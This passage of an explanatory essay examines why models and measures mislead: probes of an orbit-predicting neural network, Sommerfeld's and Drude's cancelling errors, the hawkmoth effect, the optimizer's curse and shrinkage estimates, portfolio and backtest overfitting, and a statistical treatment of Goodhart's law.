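The Othello training was still useful for other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to tell which colour had more tiles, a network with Othello training reached 95.6% accuracy and one without it reached 75.4%. A network can therefore do badly on the probe and still be a much better starting point for another task than one without that training.

The researchers also tried a small version of the force test on three leading language models of 2025, which had certainly encountered Newton's law in their training text. The prompt listed a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without labelling those ten values as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. This illustrates that a model can have learned a law and still not apply it where it is relevant, though language models have improved a lot since then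 and current ones may do better.

### Training a network to use forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training a network has no information about which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that, in the published network, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the numbers the network uses to represent each bin) recovered only about 86% of the variation in true position. A circular orbit came out as a few fuzzy clumps. Gravity depends on distance, and the network cannot get accurate distances without accurate positions.

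They then trained new networks on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed star whose mass is always the same. They supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than bins, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own small errors. They also varied the context, the number of past positions available to the networks, from 100 down to 2.

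The reason for trying two positions comes from Newton's equation of motion. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) its acceleration, then over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network given two positions has too little of the orbit to fit a curve to it, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well.

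Liu and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in various physical quantities a linear readout could recover from inside each network:

| Positions in context | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network with a long context seems to do what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. The one with a short context seems to calculate the force, as Newton would have. The long-context network made better forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less affected by noise. An experimenter choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the network whose method applies only to undisturbed orbits.

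Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Their network cannot have learned how force depends on the star's mass, because the mass never varied. They also chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. A scientist looking for an unknown law would have to guess how much history matters, and would not know which quantities to look for inside the network.

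### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original network contained information about forces and that fine-tuning it for the test damaged that information. Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so a small, narrow set of examples can overwrite what it learned earlier. In the fine-tuning data they reconstructed, every star had the same mass, whereas masses varied widely in the original training data.

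They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, fitting only a linear readout from one of its inner layers to the force. They then tested it on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |
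| Readout from the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |

The poor result from raw positions indicates that the network did much of the conversion from positions to something like force. Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after full fine-tuning and found the largest changes in its deeper layers, where the planet's speed and distance had become harder to read off but the star's mass had not.

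Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of exploding stars, and all the networks predicted the explosions badly. A readout from an unchanged network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. Since the network had predicted the explosions badly, it probably learned about the energy during fine-tuning.

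The evidence from Internò and colleagues also has limits. The narrow range of star masses may explain the failure on our solar system, but the 9,000 systems in the larger force test had stars of many different masses, and the predictions there were also poor. A correlation of 0.91 means that the readout captured about 83% of the variation in force. That is less than Liu and colleagues found in their Keplerian network, although the test by Internò and colleagues was harder because it used unfamiliar orbits. A search for the formula behind the readout found a 1/r² term plus a term that is not in Newton's law. The readout also did badly for Venus and misjudged the size of the force on Uranus by about 70%.

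Internò and colleagues have made a good case that the orbit network contained information about force, but it is not yet known whether the network used that information to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many different quantities can often be read out of a network's inner layers, and that a successful readout doesn't establish which of them the network uses.

How much this matters depends on what the network is for. Anyone who plans to fine-tune it on a small data set should take the poor force predictions seriously, whatever it had learned before that. But fine-tuning alone should not be relied on to find out what the network learned. Nobody disputes that its orbit predictions are accurate, but their accuracy does not settle the matter in either case.

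### Sommerfeld's formula

Philosophers have long argued about whether success in prediction is a sign of truth. Scientific realists think it is, at least for mature and very successful theories. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if such theories were not at least roughly true. One of the hardest cases for this view is a formula that the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld published in 1916.

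A hydrogen atom emits light only at certain wavelengths, each of which corresponds to its electron dropping from one energy level to another. Some of the resulting lines in the spectrum turn out, on close inspection, to be several lines very close together. This is the fine structure. Sommerfeld assumed that the electron travels around the nucleus in an ellipse, much like a planet, that its mass increases with its speed as relativity requires, and that only certain orbits are possible. He derived the energies

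E = mc² / √(1 + [αZ / (n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))]²)

where m is the electron's mass at rest, c the speed of light, Z the charge of the nucleus and α a constant of about 1/137. The whole numbers n_r and n_φ specify the orbit. For the second level of hydrogen, the formula gives two energies that differ by about 0.000045 electronvolts, roughly 1/75,000 of the energy that binds the electron at that level.

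In 1928 Paul Dirac published a theory of the electron that combined relativity with quantum mechanics. It led to exactly the same fine-structure formula as Sommerfeld's earlier theory, but it had no orbits. Physicists now attribute the fine structure largely to the electron's spin, a built-in angular momentum that nobody had thought of when Sommerfeld published his formula in 1916. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) notes that physicists still accept the formula for atoms with one electron (though experiments since 1947 have found small further shifts). *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) recounts that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger thought it an accident.

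The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld made two errors that cancel, ignoring both the electron's wave nature and its spin. Including the wave nature adds ½ to the whole numbers in his conditions for the allowed orbits. Keppeler, in *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations*, calculated that spin contributes a correction of the same order, and he later concluded that the two corrections happen to cancel in hydrogen.

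*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) describes a case in which the cancellation is easier to follow. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, and the ratio of the two conductivities, divided by temperature, is nearly the same for all metals, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls. His theory gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is close for a quantity he had not used to build it, and his published figure was closer still because he made a factor-of-two error. The ratio depends on the electrons' squared speed multiplied by their heat capacity. At room temperature, Drude's squared speed is about 100 times too small and his heat capacity about 100 times too large, so the two errors nearly cancel.

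Correcting just one of Drude's errors would have made the theory truer, but its prediction of the ratio would have been off by a factor of about 100. Its value for the electrons' heat capacity alone was wrong by the same factor, even though it predicted the ratio very well.

One way to check for cancelling errors is to correct one of them and see whether the result gets worse. The philosopher Peter Vickers called a realist explanation of the fine-structure success "almost certainly impossible" in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (2010), but defended one in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (2018). There he applied the check to the simpler, non-relativistic theory that preceded Sommerfeld's formula. He added the missing ½ to each of the two orbit conditions and found that the energies stayed the same, because they depend only on the sum of the two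 quantum numbers, which is still a whole number. The first supposed error therefore doesn't affect the energies, so no second error is needed to cancel it.

With relativity included, a shift of ½ does seem to change the energies, because they then depend on n_φ separately. In 1925 Schrödinger tried a wave equation that included relativity but not spin. For the second level of hydrogen, it gives a fine-structure splitting 8/3 times as large as Sommerfeld's formula does. Correcting one omission without the other therefore made the prediction worse, as it would have for Drude.

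Vickers objects that spin is built into Dirac's theory, so nobody can remove it and calculate its effect as a separate error. He concludes that Sommerfeld's theory had enough of the right mathematical structure, and that what it lacked made no difference to this formula. Schrödinger's result is hard to reconcile with the second claim, though a realist could reply that Schrödinger's equation is a different theory rather than Dirac's with the spin removed. The cancelling-errors explanation looks stronger for the fine structure, but Vickers has a good case for the simpler theory.

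Both sides agree that electrons do not travel in ellipses, although many physicists at the time took the formula as proof that they do. Under Vickers's realism, they should have believed only in the parts of the theory responsible for its success, but in 1916 nobody could tell which parts those were. The theory's failures outside its best-tested region, on ordinary helium (which has two electrons) and on some effects of magnetic fields, were warning signs. Even for hydrogen, physicists needed extra rules about which jumps between energy levels occur. The historian Helge Kragh counted six versions of the theory with different rules, and none matched the measured spectral lines perfectly.

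### The hawkmoth effect

Drude and Sommerfeld were badly wrong about the mechanism. A model that is almost right about the mechanism can still give bad forecasts if the system is chaotic, which means that small differences in its starting condition grow exponentially (the butterfly effect). Weather forecasters deal with this by running a model many times from slightly different starting points and treating the share of runs with a given outcome as its probability. But every run uses the same equations, so the method does not allow for errors in the equations. Thompson and Smith call sensitivity to such errors the hawkmoth effect.

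Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith illustrated it in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) with an imaginary pond. An apprentice forecaster models the fish population with the equation

next year's x = 4x(1 − x)

where x is the population as a share of the most the pond could hold. The real population follows a slightly different equation. The apprentice's probabilities are good for a short time, but then they become so misleading that anyone who offered bets at the corresponding odds would risk ruin. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people should not assume that a model close to the truth will give nearly correct probabilities.

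In a simplified version, suppose the real population follows the same equation as the model, but with 3.83 in place of 4. From the same starting point, the model's forecast for the following year is never off by more than 0.043. In the long run, the model's populations spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 and have a 17% chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.45 in any given year. The real population settles into a three-year cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and never lies between 0.2 and 0.45 again. Running the model from more starting points would make the 17% estimate more precise but no closer to the true figure, which is zero.

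In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and the philosopher Eric Winsberg criticise this argument. They accept that such cases exist but deny that anyone has shown them to be common. Frigg and colleagues had appealed to mathematical results showing that many systems are not structurally stable, which means that at least one kind of arbitrarily small change to their equations alters their overall pattern of behaviour. These results do not establish whether most small changes would do so, how large the effect would be or how soon it would appear. The butterfly effect is a much stronger property, because in a chaotic system almost every small change to the starting state grows quickly.

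A rough calculation supports the critics over short periods. In the apprentice's model, errors double each year on average. If the equation adds an error of size δ every year, then after n years the total is about

δ(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = (2ⁿ − 1)δ

An error of size δ in the starting population alone would grow to 2ⁿδ, which is almost the same. Over a fixed forecasting period, then, an error in the equation harms the forecast about as much as an equally large error in the starting population, and a sufficiently accurate equation gives good forecasts. The forecast becomes useless within about five years if the yearly error is 0.043, and after about 20 years if it is one millionth.

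Forecasters can often estimate how uncertain a forecast's starting point is and choose their runs accordingly, but they have no comparable way to draw a representative sample of the equations that might be true. They can compare several models, as climate scientists do, but the models may share the same mistakes.

In *An Ineffective Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reply that their critics misrepresent them. They say their claim was conditional: if a model is structurally unstable and its equations are not exactly right, there are limits in principle to the probability forecasts it can provide for decisions. General theorems do not establish how severe those limits are for a particular model and forecast.

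How much a climate model's errors matter depends largely on which results people use. In the simplified pond, the long-run average population is 0.50 in the model and 0.54 in reality. That error is modest compared with the model giving a 17% chance to something that never happens. Many climate projections are averages over decades and large regions, and their errors may be similarly modest. Detailed local probabilities are more vulnerable to errors in the model. The British government's 2009 climate projections gave probabilities for temperature and rainfall in squares 25 kilometres across, up to the end of the century. Frigg and Smith were among those who argued that the models could not support such detail.

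## Why does the option a model rates best tend to disappoint?

The models in the earlier examples had systematic faults. But chance errors alone are enough to cause the optimizer's curse, even if people use a model on exactly the kind of case they tested.

Suppose a farmer compares three varieties of wheat in a field trial. All three really yield 8 tonnes per hectare, but soil and weather randomly raise or lower each measurement, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. The measurements are unbiased, meaning each would average 8 tonnes over many trials. The farmer sows the variety with the highest measurement. Over many trials, the highest of the three measurements averages 8.85 tonnes, so the harvest will fall short of the trial result by 0.85 tonnes on average.

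Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and argued that decision analysts underappreciated it. In 1984, Harrison and March had already described "postdecision surprises", the differences between what people expect from an option they choose and what they get, and argued that these would tend to be disappointments. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value is the most likely to win it.

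### Unbiased estimates and biased choices

The proof takes one line. Let v be the true value of an option and e its estimate. Call the chosen option c, which is the one with the highest estimate, and the truly best option b. Then

e_c − v_c ≥ e_c − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last expression is the error in the estimate of the truly best option. Luck in the trial doesn't affect which option is truly best, so this error averages zero. The first expression, the disappointment, is at least as large, so it averages zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, and it does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, be independent or be equally large. The average disappointment is zero only if a truly best option always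 gets the highest estimate.

When options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment depends only on the number of options. In units of the errors' standard deviation, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. For n options with normal errors, the average disappointment can never exceed √(2 ln n), which is 5.3 for a million options. This limit assumes that errors are about equally large everywhere. Errors that grow as a search leaves the tested region can cause far greater disappointment.

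Errors that the options share cause less disappointment on average than independent errors. An analyst who compares several ways of developing one oil field, for example, may misjudge the amount of oil, which affects every estimate. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of an estimate that is 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chosen one is as likely to be too low as too high, so the average disappointment is zero.

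Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes how the problem builds up in plans that involve many decisions. An analyst may value such a plan by assuming that the better-looking option will be taken at each decision, then averaging over all the situations that might arise. Averaging normally cancels out chance errors, but it does not here, because the estimate the analyst picks at each decision is more likely to be too high than too low.

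### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, because the best one then wins more often on merit. The following figures are for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The first three columns come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper:

| Spacing between options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment | Average regret |
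|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of 1.0, because of an error in the simulation. The withdrawn figures match a different quantity, e_c − v_b, which compares the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that the two gaps always differ by the regret:

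(e_c − v_c) − (e_c − v_b) = v_b − v_c

At a spacing of 1.0, the regret is therefore 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32, and the same subtraction gives the other regrets in the table.

A disappointing result is not in itself a sign of a bad choice. Disappointment is greatest when all the options are equally good, and in that case no other choice would have been better. If the estimates for the three varieties of wheat were equally reliable and the farmer knew nothing else about them, sowing the one with the highest measurement was still the best policy. It would have been a mistake, though, to borrow money on the expectation of 8.85 tonnes.

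### Shrinking the estimates

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can fail badly when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among 30 charities. The charities' true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half. In 10,000 runs, the charity with the highest estimate was one of the poorly measured ones 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the poorly measured charities and funded the one with the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who chose the highest estimate overall.

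Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how good such options are likely to be before anyone studies them. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, then

corrected estimate = m + w(e − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the prior mean, τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the errors. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. The pull is strongest on noisy estimates.

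Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3, with an error standard deviation of 2. Option B has an estimate of 1.5, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are

- for A, 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.6;
- for B, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which gives a corrected estimate of 1.2.

A looked twice as good as B, but after the correction B looks twice as good as A.

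The original estimates need correcting even though they are unbiased. Unbiased means that options with a true value of 3 have estimates that average 3. But a person making a choice knows only the estimates, so they need the average true value of options whose estimate is 3, which the corrected estimate gives. The corrected estimate remains right after the choice, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the correction already takes into account. The average disappointment is then zero, provided that the prior and the error variances are correct.

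In titotal's simulation the correction's assumptions were true by construction, and the method worked well. The corrected ranking favoured a well-measured charity 90% of the time. When the best-looking well-measured charity was compared with the best-looking less well-measured one, the better of the two ranked higher in 75% of runs, up from about 30% before the correction.

### Where does the prior come from?

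Muehlhauser called this solution "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts that the method may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. But nobody has such data for most of philanthropists' choices. Analysts then guess instead, which Smith thinks gives critical thinking the false appearance of a mathematical method. One common guess is that all outcomes are equally likely, but Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Ben-Haim also asks where the distributions are supposed to come from.

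The choice between A and B can depend on the prior and on the size of A's error. If the prior mean is 1 instead of 0, the corrected estimates are both 1.4, and with any higher mean A's is higher. A's is also higher if the true values have a standard deviation above 1.87, or if A's error has a standard deviation below 1.22 instead of 2. Someone who can't say whether the actual figures are above or below these limits doesn't know which option is better.

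Leaving the estimates alone does not avoid the problem. Taking an estimate at face value gives it a weight of 1, which is right only if it contains no error or if the true values could be almost anything. For most decisions, that is much less plausible than a rough prior. As titotal points out, ranking options by intuition doesn't help either, because intuitive judgements also contain errors.

Analysts can often estimate the prior from the options themselves if there are enough of them. The variance of unbiased estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. So if the estimates for a hundred similar options have a variance of 5, and the error variance is known to be 4, the true values have a variance of about 1. This approach, called empirical Bayes, suits companies that run hundreds of similar experiments. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from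 Amazon, finds that when companies add up the estimated benefits of all the features they have launched, standard estimates can greatly overstate the total, while Bayesian estimates do not if the prior is correct.

GiveWell does not apply a general correction. It argues that its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem, and it makes some specific adjustments. For example, one study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised incomes, and GiveWell multiplies that gain by 0.13. titotal doubts that this is enough, because a charity whose estimate remains very uncertain after scrutiny keeps its unfair advantage.

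Chris Smith's objection seems right about unprecedented options, which have no set of similar cases. But it is weaker as a reason to do nothing, because a donor without a reliable prior can still work out, as above, which priors would change the choice. If only far-fetched priors would change it, the donor can be more confident.

### Optimised portfolios

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide money among assets if they know each asset's average return and variance, and how the assets move together. But investors have to estimate these quantities from past returns. The portfolio that is optimal under those estimates puts most weight on the assets whose returns look best, which is partly due to luck.

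DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, used seven sets of monthly returns to compare 14 portfolio models with the rule of putting an equal share into every asset. Each month, they estimated each model, typically from the previous 120 months of returns, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. They judged the results mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

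None of the 14 portfolio models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested consistently beat investing equal shares in every asset. For a set of American industry sectors, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when they fitted and judged it on the same data, but only 0.08 on later months, compared with 0.19 for equal shares.

One of their examples shows why small errors matter so much. Two assets each return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The investor expects a return of 14.4%, but the true average is still 8%, and the standard deviation has risen from 20% to 26%.

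Markets change over time, so luck may not be the only reason for the poor later results. DeMiguel and colleagues therefore also calculated how much data the method would need to beat equal shares if the behaviour of returns never changed. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, so estimation error alone could account for the failure.

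Shrinkage helped less than the theory might suggest. A standard Bayesian version of Markowitz's method did only slightly better than the original, because it still relied too heavily on the estimated returns. The more successful models tended to ignore these estimates, which were the noisiest, and just minimise risk, with no bets against any asset allowed.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no model won on every data set, but more of them beat equal shares than in the original study. On one set of 24 portfolios, even the uncorrected Markowitz method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 after trading costs, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. Optimising can therefore help, but only when the gain from it is larger than the loss from the errors, and in these data it often was not.

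### Trading rules that worked in the past

Investors also choose among trading rules by backtesting them, which means calculating how much each rule would have earned in the past. Suppose someone backtests ten rules on five years of data and none of them has any merit. Each rule's annual Sharpe ratio in the backtest then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The highest of the ten ratios will average about 1.54 × 0.45 = 0.69, which is slightly above the annual ratio of about 0.65 (0.19 monthly) for the equal-share portfolio of industry sectors.

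Bailey and colleagues proved in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that it takes relatively few attempts to find a rule with high simulated performance. Most analysts do not report how many attempts they made, so an investor who sees only the winning backtest cannot tell how impressive it is.

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading rules written by users of Quantopian, an online platform for amateur and professional investors. Each rule had at least six months of market data from after its author finished it. A rule's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in its later Sharpe ratio.

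This figure makes backtests look slightly worse than they are, because luck also affects the later results. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the rules' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for rules that their authors had backtested more often, which is more direct evidence of a selection effect. Some other backtest features, such as how much a rule's returns fluctuated, predicted later performance better than the Sharpe ratio did, perhaps because authors had not been trying to maximise them.

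### Winners of experiments

Between 1985 and 1988, an American programme called JOBSTART offered young high-school dropouts training and help finding work. Researchers at 13 sites randomly assigned applicants to the programme or to a control group. The programme had little effect on earnings at 12 sites, but at the thirteenth, in San Jose, California, it raised earnings in the third and fourth years after enrolment by a total of more than $6,500 per person. The US Department of Labor then had 12 other sites copy the San Jose programme. Participants at those sites earned $1,135 less than the control group over the same period, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

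This looks like a clear case of the optimizer's curse. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) tested whether it was. They first simulated 13 sites with errors like those in JOBSTART. Because noise exaggerates the differences between sites, they made the true effects about half as spread out as the estimates. The winning site's estimate was too high in 85% to 90% of simulations, typically by almost $2,000, and its usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

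They then corrected the actual San Jose estimate with a method that needs no prior. San Jose could only have won with an estimate above the runner-up's, so they considered only outcomes above that level and solved for the true effect that would make the observed estimate the median of those outcomes. Suppose the winner's estimate is 3 and every estimate has an error standard deviation of 1. If the runner-up's estimate is 0, the corrected estimate is still almost exactly 3. If the runner-up's estimate is 2.5, the corrected estimate is about 1.9.

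San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3, so luck in the selection could not explain the later failure. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the original study's margins of error from its reported significance levels, but the true margins would have to be at least 1.72 times as large to change the conclusion, which would contradict those levels. The programme probably did work in San Jose and not elsewhere. The San Jose centre, for example, had close links with local employers that other sites may have been unable to reproduce. The nutrition programme that worked in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh failed in the same way, and correcting for the optimizer's curse would not have prevented either failure.

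The curse had a larger effect in a second application. Researchers had estimated how much children from poor families in each American neighbourhood went on to earn, and housing authorities in the Seattle area had used such estimates to choose which neighbourhoods to encourage families to move to. Andrews and colleagues selected neighbourhoods in the same way for 50 urban areas. Taken at face value, the estimates put adult income 12.25 percentile points higher for children who grew up in the selected neighbourhoods than for those who grew up where families with housing vouchers typically lived. The method described above reduced this gap by a third, to 8.19 points on average, though the selected neighbourhoods still looked clearly better.

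That correction can be very imprecise when the top two estimates are close. In the example with an estimate of 3, a runner-up at 2.9 would lower the winner's corrected estimate to about −3.8, which few people would believe. For the neighbourhoods, the average width of the 95% confidence intervals grew from 1.13 points to 21.46. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid for most purposes, which also requires the true value to lie within a broad interval around the estimate. The hybrid gave an advantage of 10.27 points and intervals 3.58 points wide. However, its guarantee holds on average over all the options that might have won, not for each particular winner.

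They also checked the original researchers' empirical Bayes method, which assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution. The assumption fitted poorly in some areas. Across the 50 areas, the method's 95% intervals contained the truth in 1% to just over 80% of simulations. This supports Chris Smith's concern about priors, even though the researchers had far more data than most charity evaluators.

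A simpler safeguard is to choose the winner with half the data and estimate its value with the other half, whose errors did not influence the choice. This removes the bias but leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing with half the data reduced the average true effect at the selected site by $514, or about 26%.

Berman and colleagues compared several such methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which splits the data repeatedly and swaps the roles of the parts, gave the most accurate estimates of the winner's value. When one treatment was far better than the rest, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate. Uncorrected estimates from the full data were also best for choosing which treatment to adopt, whenever the treatments differed at all. These experiments measured every treatment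 about equally well, so they do not contradict the case of A and B, where the correction changed the choice because one estimate was four times as noisy as the other.

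## When does optimising a measure harder make the real result worse?

Over-optimisation leaves people worse off than if they had stopped optimising earlier, whereas a disappointing choice can still be the best one available. Whether over-optimisation happens depends on how the measure differs from the real result.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, which Garrabrant had listed earlier. A basketball coach who recruits by height could run into all of them:

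- Regressional: selecting for a high measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest player is rarely the best.
- Extremal: at extreme values the usual relationship breaks down. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A coach could make the whole team taller with high-heeled shoes.
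- Adversarial: other people exploit the measure for their own ends. Some young players have exaggerated their height to impress scouts.

Regressional failure, which includes the optimizer's curse, occurs whenever a measure is inexact. It is usually the mildest of the four, because a higher measure still tends to mean a better option, though by less than it appears. Causal failure happens only when someone intervenes, so a coach who only picks people who are already tall avoids it. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, but enough windmills in one area can change the wind so much that the model no longer holds.

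Extremal failure comes in two forms. In one, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people have assumed too simple a form for it, as the agronomist did by fitting a straight line to a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Better use of the existing data might have prevented the agronomist's mistake, but no analysis of measurements near the ground would show what happens higher up.

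### A cloud of points inside a circle

Garrabrant illustrated extremal failure with a cloud of points. Each point is an option, with its score on the measure on one axis and its value on the true objective on the other. The two are correlated and follow bell curves, except that no option can lie outside a circle around the centre. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest score. At first, drawing more points also raises the chosen point's true value. With enough points, though, the chosen point lies at the far edge of the circle along the measure's axis, where the true value is only average.

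Suppose that the measure and the goal each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that the circle has a radius of 5. The average goal of options with a given measure is then as follows:

| Measure | Average goal with no circle | Average goal inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
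| 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The goal is highest when the measure is about 3.65, which a search over 10,000 points would typically reach. A search over 100 million points would typically reach a measure of 4.5, where the goal is about 2.0, no better than if you had searched about a hundred points.

The circle excludes only about one point in 5,000, so it hardly affects the correlation. An analyst who studied a few hundred ordinary options would see a strong relationship and no sign of a limit.

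### Light and heavy tails

A measure can also fail without any such boundary, because of how its errors are distributed. Suppose that

M = G + error

where M is the measure, G is the goal and the error is independent of the goal. To represent harder and harder optimisation, keep only the options whose measure exceeds a threshold m, and raise m. The question is what happens to the average goal of the options that remain.

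The answer depends mainly on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. It falls very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and much more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. The usual dividing line is the exponential distribution, in which each additional unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor.

A measure that is the sum of the goal and an error can reach 6 with a goal of 3 and an error of 3, or with a goal of 0 and an error of 6. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so a high measure usually indicates a high goal. But if the probability of a value x is proportional to e^(−√|x|), which has a heavy tail, the uneven split is 2.8 times as likely as the even one. For a measure of 100, it is 63 times as likely. An extreme measure then usually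 comes from an extreme goal or an extreme error, but not both, and the one with the heavier tail is the more likely source.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four possible outcomes as the threshold rises:

| Outcome | Average goal of the selected options | Correlation between measure and goal among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | rises to its maximum | stays positive |
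| Benign | rises to its maximum | falls to zero |
| Weak | stays below some level short of its maximum | any |
| Strong | falls to its minimum | any |

The maximum may be infinite. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, there may be no Goodhart effect, because extreme values of the measure then come almost entirely from extreme values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that, for two common heavy-tailed distributions of this kind, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top options approaches 1.

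When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the outcome is benign. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. For a high threshold, the average goal of the selected options is about

4 / (4 + 1) × m = 0.8m

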